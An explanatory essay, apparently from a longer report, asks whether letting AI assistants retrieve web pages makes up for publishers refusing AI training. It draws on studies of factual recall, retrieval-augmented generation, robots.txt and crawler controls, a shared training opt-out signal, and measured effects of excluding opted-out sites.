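# Can retrieval make up for reliable sources that refuse AI training?

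## How a model comes by a fact, and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google's search results both use such models. When one of these systems answers a factual question, the model may have learned the fact in training, from text that its makers collected months or years earlier. Or the system may have just fetched a web page and added the page's text to the model's input.

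Publishers can treat these two uses differently. Many now refuse to let AI companies train on their pages (a training opt-out), but some of them still let an assistant fetch a page to answer a question. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites refuse at least one AI crawler, a program that collects web pages for an AI company, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If good sources are leaving the training data faster than bad ones, it matters a lot whether fetching a page when a user asks a question makes up for never having trained on it. The replacement claim is that it does.

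Suppose a woman of 67 asks an assistant whether she should start taking a low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. Suppose also that the best answer is in an article on JAMA Network, the site of the American Medical Association's journals, which advises against starting at her age, while many older pages elsewhere recommend the tablets. JAMA Network is a realistic example because its robots.txt file, which sets out what automated visitors may fetch, refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) list it with WebMD and Healthline among the medical sites they removed from a training corpus for this reason.

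### What pretraining leaves in the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model's makers gather a very large corpus and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Only the weights remain when training ends. They contain no copy of the JAMA article that the model could look up, only whatever effect the article had on weights that every other document also changed. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can answer from its weights alone, without a document to consult.

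A model retains little from a single document. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers added invented facts to a model's pretraining data and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. In a related experiment, models could answer questions about a fact only if it had appeared in the pretraining data in several different phrasings.

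So the number of times a fact appears in the training text ought to predict whether a model can recall it, and it does. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the chance of correct recall rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained small models on English Wikipedia, with every mention of a person, place or organisation labelled. On a standard set of questions, the models got 7.4% right overall, but 66% where the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training text. SmolLM-1.7B, a somewhat larger model trained on far more text, got 14.9% right overall and 73% on the questions about frequent pairs. The extra text helped somewhat with rare facts, but the model still couldn't recall most of them.

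A model that lacks a fact may invent one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation starts from an old statistical result that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the share the sample missed. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that is missing from its training data, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so guessing scores better. *PhantomBench* (2026) identifies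 healthcare and law as fields of particular concern, because rare terms are common there and users often cannot spot an invented answer.

The aspirin question is in one respect worse than a question about a birthday, because even without the JAMA article the corpus contains plenty about aspirin and the heart. We are supposing that much of this material is out of date, so the model would probably give a fluent answer that recommends the tablets.

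*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much of this still applies to large recent models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning first). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. The gap between popular and obscure facts was a few percentage points in encoding but often more than 25% in recall.

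Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because training pipelines are likely to favour it, so its near-complete encoding is weak evidence about how well models know a text that a developer has left out. The result does show a second way for the parametric route to fail, because a model can have a fact in its weights and still not produce it when someone asks.

A fact can also remain in the training data when a page that reports it is left out. Fan and colleagues still found passages of New York Times text in their filtered corpus, because other sites had republished them. If a hospital's website and a few newspapers have reported what the JAMA article advises, a model can learn the advice from them. An opt-out therefore mostly removes repetitions of a well-known finding, but it removes a finding entirely if nobody else wrote it up.

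### What happens when a system retrieves

Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to read. The standard name for this method, retrieval-augmented generation, comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a pretrained model, the "parametric memory", to a searchable collection of text, the "non-parametric memory", and showed that swapping in a newer collection could update the system's answers without retraining the model. Such a collection is now usually called a datastore.

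Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program cuts the documents into passages and, in the most common design, converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The system converts each question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version, in which the system pastes the five best-matching passages one after another into the prompt (the text that the model receives), adds the question, and lets the model answer.

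Commercial assistants search the web, which involves more steps. Our 67-year-old might type "should I be on baby aspirin?", a poor search query. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the assistant typically rewrites the user's words into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results, and may then send more specific queries. Google's guide for website owners uses the term "query fan-out" for its version, in which the model generates several related queries at once. For the aspirin question, these might be "low-dose aspirin first heart attack over 60" and "daily aspirin bleeding risk older adults".

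The queries then go to an index, a catalogue of pages that crawlers have already visited. A page outside the index cannot turn up, however good it is. To appear in Google's AI answers, a page must be in the search index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. The site must also be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. To appear in ChatGPT's answers, a site must let in OpenAI's search crawler.

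A ranking system then picks a handful of the thousands of pages that mention aspirin and the heart. Google uses its core search ranking for this and calls the whole procedure "grounding", the search companies' word for basing an AI answer on retrieved pages. Text from the chosen pages goes into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to pages that support it. OpenAI warns users that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises them to open the source.

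Retrieving an article doesn't change the model's weights, so if another user asks the same question a minute later, the system has to find the article again. The model also uses those weights to interpret the article, so its understanding of a phrase like "net benefit" or "primary prevention" comes from training on other people's text.

### The claim and its premises

The replacement claim is that retrieving a source when answering makes up for its absence from training. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built a system on this idea. They trained a model only on text in the public domain or under permissive licences, and kept copyrighted and private text in a datastore that the model retrieves from when answering. This is attractive because an owner who changes their mind can have a document deleted from the datastore, after which it has no influence on any answer.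 Nobody knows how to reliably remove a document's influence from a model's weights.

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true:

1. The assistant may fetch the source although nobody may train on it. If JAMA Network turns away search crawlers along with training crawlers, there is nothing to retrieve.
2. What the model loses through exclusion is something that a passage can give back. A sentence advising people over 60 not to start aspirin fits in a passage. A feel for medical evidence, built up from thousands of articles, may not.
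3. The system finds the source. The woman's question has to lead to this article, past all the other pages about aspirin.
4. The model gives the passage due weight. When a passage contradicts what the model would have answered from its weights (a knowledge conflict), the model has to be willing to drop its own answer, though not for any page that happens to disagree.
5. The system can tell good sources from bad. The JAMA article may arrive in the prompt next to a supplement seller's blog.

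People can also mean two different things by "makes up for", and much of the disagreement about retrieval seems to come from confusing the two. The weak test is whether a model that uses retrieval but did not train on the source does as well as one that trained on it but has no retrieval. The strong test is whether it does as well as a model that trained on the source and also has retrieval.

The experiment by Min and colleagues shows how far apart the verdicts can be. They measured perplexity, which says how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability p₁ to the token that really came first, p₂ to the second and so on up to the T-th, then

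perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T ).

A model that gives every actual token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. On eight kinds of text that lay mostly outside its training data, including news, books and clinical notes, the permissively trained model averaged 19.0 without the datastore and 12.0 with it. Pythia, a model of similar size and training cost that was trained mostly on restricted text, averaged 11.3 without a datastore, so the permissively trained model fell just short on the weak test. When Min and colleagues gave Pythia a datastore as well, it also improved, and it scored better than their own model.

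A passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the model's top choice, so perplexity can improve when accuracy does not. Singh and colleagues measured both and found that retrieval lowered the perplexity of the correct answer most for small, lightly trained models, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions most for larger, better trained ones. They conclude that retrieval is "not a uniform substitute for pretraining".

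The strong test is the one that matters for a decision made today, because the big assistants already search the web. A developer who wants to know what an assistant loses when sources opt out is therefore comparing two systems that both retrieve. The weak test is still worth running because it shows whether a datastore can supply the missing information at all.

### Keeping the accounts

A small piece of arithmetic keeps the premises from blurring together. Let a be the chance that the source is accessible to the assistant, f the chance that the system finds it if it is accessible, u the accuracy of the answer with the source in the prompt, and w the accuracy without it. The source is in the prompt with probability a·f, so

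P(correct) = a·f·u + (1 − a·f)·w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 0.6, f = 0.8, u = 0.9 and w = 0.5 for questions like the one about aspirin. The source then reaches the prompt 48% of the time, and P(correct) is 0.432 + 0.26, or about 0.69. If every such publisher let assistants in (a = 1), P(correct) would be 0.82. That is still below 0.9 because the search misses the source one time in five.

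Rearranging the identity gives P(correct) = w + a·f·(u − w). Access (a), finding (f) and the benefit of reading (u − w) are multiplied, so retrieval adds nothing if any one of them is zero. For example, a model gains nothing from an article that the crawler could not reach, however well it reads.

The term w covers every case in which the source is missing from the prompt, including many in which the system has retrieved something else. Retrieving the hospital's summary of the JAMA article raises w, while retrieving the supplement seller's page may lower it below what it would be with no search at all. The ability to tell good sources from bad therefore matters even when the best source is unavailable.

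Exclusion from training also affects w, and perhaps u. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the article in the prompt, a model trained on it gets 0.7 and a model not trained on it gets 0.5, and that both get 0.9 with the article in the prompt.

| System (invented numbers) | a = 0.6 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the source, with retrieval | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Trained on the source, no retrieval | 0.70 | 0.70 |
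| Trained on the source, with retrieval | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With full access, retrieval passes the weak test comfortably but fails the strong one by four points. The whole gap comes from questions where the search missed the article but the trained model could still answer from its weights. The gap would disappear if the search never missed, or if training on the article had added nothing, which may well be true of advice that fifty other sites repeat. It would widen if training on medical articles also made the model better at reading them, because u would then differ between the two systems too.

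Anyone putting measured numbers into the formula has to take w from the questions for which the source did not reach the model. Obscure facts tend to be hard to recall and may also be hard to find. If so, a w averaged over all questions, including easy ones, will make the system look better than it is.

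## What sites can refuse, and which sites do

The replacement claim depends on a publisher refusing training but permitting reading. The publisher needs a way to express both choices, and AI companies have to honour them. The arithmetic above includes these conditions in *a*, the chance that an assistant can get at the source. That chance depends a good deal on which assistant the reader uses.

### Four uses and their controls

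*Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) distinguishes four ways an AI company might use a site's pages: training models on them, indexing them for web search, building AI answers from pages already in a search index, and visiting a page when a user's request calls for it. A site can refuse any of these without refusing the others, but it has to put the refusals in different places.

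Training and search indexing both rely on crawlers, which mostly obey robots.txt, a file where a site names crawlers and lists the paths they should avoid. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for the two purposes. According to its documentation, a site can disallow GPTBot to refuse training and OAI-SearchBot to stay out of ChatGPT's search results. The replacement claim depends on sites disallowing GPTBot but not OAI-SearchBot. Fox points out that disallowing GPTBot only affects future models.

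Google's training control, Google-Extended, is a name that a site can list in robots.txt as if it were a crawler. No crawler has that name, but the setting governs what Google may do with pages its ordinary crawlers collect. According to PPC Land, it covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps (Google's chat assistant) and Vertex AI (its service for developers). Disallowing it does not affect a site's place in Google Search.

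A publisher could keep its pages out of AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of Google's search results, by leaving Google's index, but it would also lose its ordinary search traffic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority pressed Google for a better option and had imposed a binding requirement by June 2026. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced a new Search Console setting that stops it from using a site's pages as input to AI answers in Search, without affecting the site's ranking. Google warns in its help pages that content from other sites will still be available and may look similar. If JAMA Network used the setting, its aspirin article would stay out of AI Overviews, but a hospital's summary of the article could still appear there.

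Visits on behalf of a user are the hardest to refuse. If our 67-year-old pastes a link to the article into ChatGPT, a program called ChatGPT-User may fetch it. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person started the visit. Google says its common crawlers always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically, but its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" the file. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says the same about its own fetcher, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

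The argument for ignoring robots.txt is that the fetcher does what a browser does, and nobody expects a browser to check the file. The argument against is that a browser shows the reader the publisher's own page, including its advertisements and subscription offer, whereas an assistant may give the reader only a summary. The disagreement also affects the statistics, because TollBit, a company that monitors AI bots for publishers, counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Its count will therefore include visits that OpenAI considers legitimate.

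A site that wants to keep these fetchers out has to refuse them at the server. Fox advises returning a 403 code, the standard "forbidden" response, whenever a visitor gives the name of an unwanted fetcher. The site can do this itself or through its content delivery network, an intermediary that passes its pages to visitors. A program that gives a false name will get past this check.

Some sites also lose retrieval by accident. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, offers a "Block" setting for AI training that also stops Googlebot and Bingbot from crawling the site for search. A customer who wants to refuse only training has to choose "Disallow AI Training" instead. Few publishers would guess that blocking Googlebot also keeps a site out of Brave's search index, which Claude uses. Fox advises owners to look for blocks that their host or another department set up without telling them.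 The value of a can therefore be lower than publishers intend, as well as higher.

### A shared signal for training

A site that objects to all AI training has until now had to name every company's crawler. That is a long list, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 63 names to check for when they compiled one. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared support for a single rule that would do the job for all of them. Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it that day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes the draft's example:

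```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line would normally name a crawler, but here it names a purpose, which the draft calls a "policy token". The other two lines follow the usual robots.txt rule that the longest matching path takes precedence. The slash matches every page on the site, but the press kit also matches a longer path, so the site refuses training on everything except the press kit.

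Many existing crawlers can already parse Kelley's line because it reuses the old format. The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) was already discussing another method, which puts a new "Content-Usage" statement in robots.txt or in the header that a server sends with a page. Many crawlers would have to change before they could read such a line in robots.txt. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) notes that Google's software for reading robots.txt drops any line it does not recognise.

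Under the draft, a wildcard rule does not match the token. A site owner might expect it to, since a group of rules in robots.txt that begins with "User-Agent: *" applies to any crawler the file does not name. This is because a site that years ago let all crawlers in everywhere except its login pages would otherwise appear to have consented to AI training on nearly everything it publishes, though its owner was thinking only about search engines. Under Kelley's rule, a file without the token expresses no preference about training, and no robots.txt file contained the token when he wrote the draft.

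The signal also governs use rather than crawling, so a crawler that respects it may still fetch the page. This distinction is useful because one copy of a page can go into both a search index and a training corpus, and the publisher may object only to the second use. The IETF defends this approach for preferences in general, arguing that search engines use AI in so many steps that publishers gain little by stating which tools are allowed, but can usefully state which purposes are. A publisher who wants to stop the visits themselves, perhaps because they overload the server, still needs a rule for each crawler or a block at the server.

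Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to do so in early 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and says that its existing crawler controls will stay (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun to implement the draft but gave no date. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta has made no commitment, although a spokesperson said that it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

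### Refusing training and staying readable

A publisher who uses only the shared opt-out has refused training. Whether that opt-out also affects retrieval depends on the company, and Google and Microsoft have taken opposite approaches.

Google announced in *Supporting a shared AI training control for websites* that if a site uses the shared signal to refuse training and has no rule of its own for Google-Extended, Google will act as though the site had disallowed Google-Extended (main passage quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). Google-Extended also covers grounding, so the site's pages drop out of the answers in Gemini Apps. Adding a line that allows Google-Extended makes the site eligible for those answers again, but it also permits Google to train on the site's pages. Sasson found no way in Google's crawler documentation to refuse the training and keep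 the grounding.

Microsoft lets sites decide on training and grounding separately. Its announcement, *Your content, your choice*, pairs the shared training signal with a grounding preference that a site sets page by page. A publisher can, for example, refuse to let Microsoft train on its articles but still allow Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to cite them (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Grounding is allowed unless the site refuses it. An intermediate setting, DisallowExtended, keeps a page available to Copilot and Bing but withholds it from Web IQ, a grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. An assistant that relies on Web IQ could therefore miss an article that Copilot can read.

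The table shows where a page would stand once the companies honour the signal, if its site had written only the shared training opt-out.

| Where the reader asks | Can the answer still draw on the page? | Control that decides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | Yes | Rule for OAI-SearchBot |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes | Search Console setting |
| Gemini Apps | No | Google-Extended |
| Copilot and Bing's AI Mode | Yes | Microsoft's grounding preference |

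So the first premise of the replacement claim is false for Gemini Apps, by design. However good Google's search is, a woman who asks Gemini Apps about aspirin will not get an answer grounded in a journal that has refused training. She might get an answer grounded in that journal if she asks the same question in Google Search.

Microsoft's changeover may temporarily make more pages available to its AI than publishers want. Sites have used two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit what Microsoft's AI does with their pages, but Microsoft will stop honoring them for this purpose on 1 March 2027. A page without a new preference by then will default to allowing grounding until Microsoft crawls it again. Sasson also warns that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's other pages. A publisher who converts a few pages early could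 therefore expose the rest. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference, which lasts until 30 September 2027.

Most publishers have a commercial reason to refuse training but allow grounding, as Microsoft lets them do. Training sends no readers back to the site, while a grounded answer usually carries a link, and both Google and Microsoft tell publishers that refusing grounding reduces their visibility. Fox recalls that some news publishers once wanted to leave Google News because they believed readers would come to them directly, but readers did not. Publishers have less reason to allow grounding now, though, if people are satisfied with the AI's answer and don't click the link.

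### What the critics object to

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks the signal covers the wrong part of the problem, or at least too little of it. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, observes that the industry has shifted its attention from training to inference, when a finished model answers questions. The signal covers neither inference nor search. Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, could have given sites a simple way to accept search and refuse training in one place.

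The standards work helps to explain the omission. AIPREF has been trying for nearly two years to agree on what its terms mean. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) sets out the categories of use for which a site could state a preference. According to Cooper, the group has nearly settled its definition of training and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, after heated discussion. It is still arguing about a broader category that would include grounding. Google replies that sites benefit from the finished definition now, while talks about the others continue. That seems reasonable, but it leaves retrieval under each company's own rules, and Google's rule is the one that joins training to grounding.

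Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects to four large companies agreeing to adopt a document that the IETF has not reviewed, and calls this "the antithesis" of how standards are supposed to come about. Kelley's document is an individual draft with no formal standing, and the IETF receives more than a thousand such drafts a year. Cooper expects this may not matter much, since a signal that all four companies read could become the standard in practice. Google presents the signal as a response to requests from publishers, civil society groups and regulators, and says it will keep refining it through the IETF.

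Springer also dislikes the default, and reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher opts out. Strictly, a site that does nothing has expressed no preference, which is different from giving permission. I suspect the difference will reassure few publishers, because a company that trains on everything without a stated objection will treat both the same way.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent publishers, calls the token "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages. A preference about use could apply to any copy of a page, but only if the company checks the original site's robots.txt before training on that copy. Bannister still sees some value in the token as one of many controls.

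The draft does not require companies to comply. The closest thing to an obligation is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to respecting preferences that sites express in machine-readable form. Signing is voluntary, though most of the largest American and European developers have signed.

ScalePost, a firm that measures how publishers appear in AI products, tracked more than 50 publisher properties and found that only 0.15% of the four companies' roughly one billion requests in 30 days were for robots.txt files. This low percentage is poor evidence that crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages under its rules. The requests for robots.txt also total about 1.5 million, or up to a thousand a day for each property.

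### Which sites refuse

The best evidence on which sites refuse comes from the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues that found the gap between reputable and misinformation sites. They drew both groups from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets by hand for bias and accuracy. The reputable group had 3,369 sites with high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and the misinformation group had 710 sites with low ones. They fetched each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world and looked for rules that barred any of the 63 AI names from the whole site.

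The figures of 60.0% and 9.1% are shares of the sites that had a valid robots.txt file. Misinformation sites more often have no file, which a crawler may take as permission. As shares of all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%, so the gap barely changes. Popularity might explain part of the gap, since large sites have more staff to maintain a robots.txt file. Of the 14 reachable misinformation sites in the web's top 10,000, four restricted AI crawlers in some way. That is a higher share than among misinformation sites as a whole, but 14 sites are too few to settle much.

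Which visitors the reputable sites refuse matters more for the replacement claim. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also examined old copies of the files in the Internet Archive, and their figures can be used to compare OpenAI's training crawler with the program that visits pages for ChatGPT's users.

| Reputable news sites that refuse | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Sept 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
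| GPTBot (training) | 45.1% | 52.7% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| ChatGPT-User (visits for a user) | 25.2% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 45.1% |

Refusals of the training crawler, GPTBot, levelled off in the spring of 2024, while refusals of the user's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, kept rising and had nearly caught up a year later. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites refused GPTBot and 45.1% refused ChatGPT-User. Just under 60% refused at least one AI name, so at least 37.6% must have refused both (52.5 + 45.1 − 60). Between 72% and 86% of the sites that refused GPTBot therefore also refused ChatGPT-User. Only a minority of the sites that refused training still let an assistant read their pages, as the replacement claim assumes publishers will.

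These refusals may have less effect than they appear to. OpenAI does not promise to apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, and it uses OAI-SearchBot to decide what can appear in ChatGPT's search. OAI-SearchBot was not among the seven names that reputable sites refused most often. Many publishers may have meant to keep their articles out of ChatGPT's answers and named the wrong program. Others may have copied a public list of AI crawlers, which would fit the average of 15.5 AI names in a reputable site's file. In either case, a is probably higher for ChatGPT than it would be if publishers' stated wishes were followed, and it could fall if they correct their files.

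Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested which sites block AI crawlers at the server. They requested each homepage under a neutral name, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, and repeated the neutral request as a control. They counted a site as blocking if it answered the neutral requests but refused the others.

| Sites that block at the server | Reputable news | Misinformation |
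|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

For ClaudeBot, the gap between reputable and misinformation sites disappears. Nearly half of the reputable sites that blocked both crawler names also disallowed both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Many misinformation sites may block crawlers through a hosting company's default settings, without ever having made a decision about AI, though the study did not test this. Misinformation is less open to AI crawlers than the 9.1% figure suggests, but the test covered only two names and one location, so it cannot show how large the true gap is.

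The share of reputable sites that refuse at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. These figures mostly cover English-language news, and medical publishers such as JAMA Network may behave differently. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had no access to any company's training data, so they could measure refusals but not what is missing from the data as a result.

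Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that in 2026 nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that only 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had rules for named AI crawlers, and such rules can allow a crawler as well as refuse it. Refusal therefore seems concentrated among prominent sites, which are often the ones a careful reader would want an assistant to consult.

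### Disputes and licences over retrieval

Publishers have also begun to contest retrieval itself. In June 2024, press reports accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt, and the New York Times later sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 reputable news sites that had allowed Perplexity's crawler partial access blocked it completely in July 2024. By January 2025, 38.6% of the reputable sites refused the crawler, up from 18.0% four months earlier. Zyte notes that lawyers still disagree about the legal force of robots.txt.

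Other publishers sell access. Abu-Fadel reports that real-time retrieval has become an important part of some licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies. A licence can let one company's assistant read a site whose robots.txt file disallows the others, so the public file may understate what a particular assistant can read. Two people who ask different assistants the same question about aspirin on the same day may also get answers from different sources because only one of the companies has paid.

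## What a model loses when refusing sources are left out of training

A training opt-out affects the answers an assistant gives when the publisher's page does not reach the prompt, which is the accuracy w in the arithmetic above. To find out by how much, researchers can train two models that differ in only one respect: whether the opted-out pages were in the corpus. Fan and colleagues call the difference between their scores on a test the data compliance gap:

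gap = score with the opted-out pages − score without them

A positive gap means that leaving the sources out made the model perform worse. The gap varies with the test, the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, so no single figure suits every purpose.

### A gap close to zero

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl follows each site's robots.txt file as of the day of the crawl, so the collection still held pages from sites that refused later. In January 2025, the researchers checked the files again and removed every page then closed to the AI crawlers on their list. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens, and news, science and health sites lost the most pages.

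They then trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The models had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is very small by current standards. The first trained on the full corpus and the second on the filtered corpus. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate every newspaper opting out.

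| Test (% correct) | Guessing | Full corpus | Opted-out pages removed | All listed news removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks | – | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Questions on New York Times articles | 25 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

On average the filtered model did slightly better, but its lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two nouns a sentence refers to. There is no obvious reason why removing news and medical pages would help with those. On the other nine benchmarks, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 41.4 and the filtered model 41.1. CommonsenseQA could not have shown a loss, because all three models scored at about chance. The average is therefore good evidence that exclusion did no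 broad damage to small models, but it is a poor test of whether they lost particular facts.

The New York Times questions are a closer test of what the opt-outs removed. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote 1,000 four-option questions from the newspaper's articles. If a model has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By that reckoning, the model trained on the full corpus had learned about 5% of the answers and the filtered model about 3%. That would be a large proportional loss, but the scores differ by only 14 questions in 1,000, or 1.4 points, which is about the sampling error of each score. A filtered model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, and one with news pages added back near the end of training scored 30.1%.

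These models had learned so little about the articles that excluding the articles could not remove much knowledge. Two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, answered 91.7% and 89.8% of the questions without seeing the articles. Either large models have already learned most of these facts, or the wording of the questions reveals many of the answers. If the wording reveals them, a large model might lose the facts and still score almost as well on this test.

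### Where losses appeared

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The filtered model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims deliberately altered to mislead a model. The researchers suggest that this is because scientific and biomedical pages contain many tables and newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, but they did not test either explanation separately. Even the model trained without the 1,158 publishers did no worse on questions about politics and about facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to matter most.

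The medical experiment used a method that took less compute. It started with a model trained without the opted-out pages and added some of them in the last stage of training. The medical pages came from nine sites, including JAMA Network.

| Test (% correct) | Total training | Medical pages left out | Medical pages restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 100 billion tokens | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4 | 63.0 |
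| Public health and science claims | 100 billion tokens | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Public health and science claims | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5 | 46.9 |

The gain on PubMedQA appears only after the longer training. The standard test has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight more right answers, which chance could easily produce. However, the second medical test moved the same way, and restoring news or mathematics pages changed the PubMedQA score by only 0.2 points, which makes a real loss more plausible. In its usual form, PubMedQA supplies a study's abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe, so the medical pages may have made the model better at reading medical text rather than given it facts to recall. In the terms used earlier, that would be a change in u as well as w.

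The researchers restored very little text. The nine medical sites had about 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 4.5 trillion, and the researchers kept that proportion when they put the sites back. This added roughly 220 million tokens to the final stage of the longer run and 22 million to that of the shorter one. The ten news sites, restored in a separate run, had only about a tenth as much text as the medical sites, so it is not surprising that restoring them made no clear difference, and the result doesn't show that news is worthless.

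### Copies of the excluded text

Fan and colleagues think excluding news sites hurts the model so little because other sites carry the same facts. They searched both corpora for runs of 50 tokens that also appear in New York Times articles. Such runs appeared in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% in the filtered corpus. One match was an article on a small communications blog about Google's quantum computing laboratory. Sometimes the refusing site had copied the text from elsewhere. Medical Xpress, a health news site, had carried a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, and an Australian site carried the same release.

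This search finds only near-verbatim copies, so it misses facts that remain in the corpus in different words. The news stories used for *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, had appeared in ten outlets on average. If 60% of outlets refuse training, as among the reputable news sites described earlier, and each decides independently, the probability that a story carried by ten outlets is missing from the corpus is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The probability is 22% for a story carried by three outlets and 60% for an exclusive.

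Outlets don't decide independently whether to allow AI training. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a collection of 21.7 million Swedish articles from the publisher Bonnier News, whose outlets often print one another's stories. If the company refused training for all its outlets, the training data would lose both the original stories and those copies.

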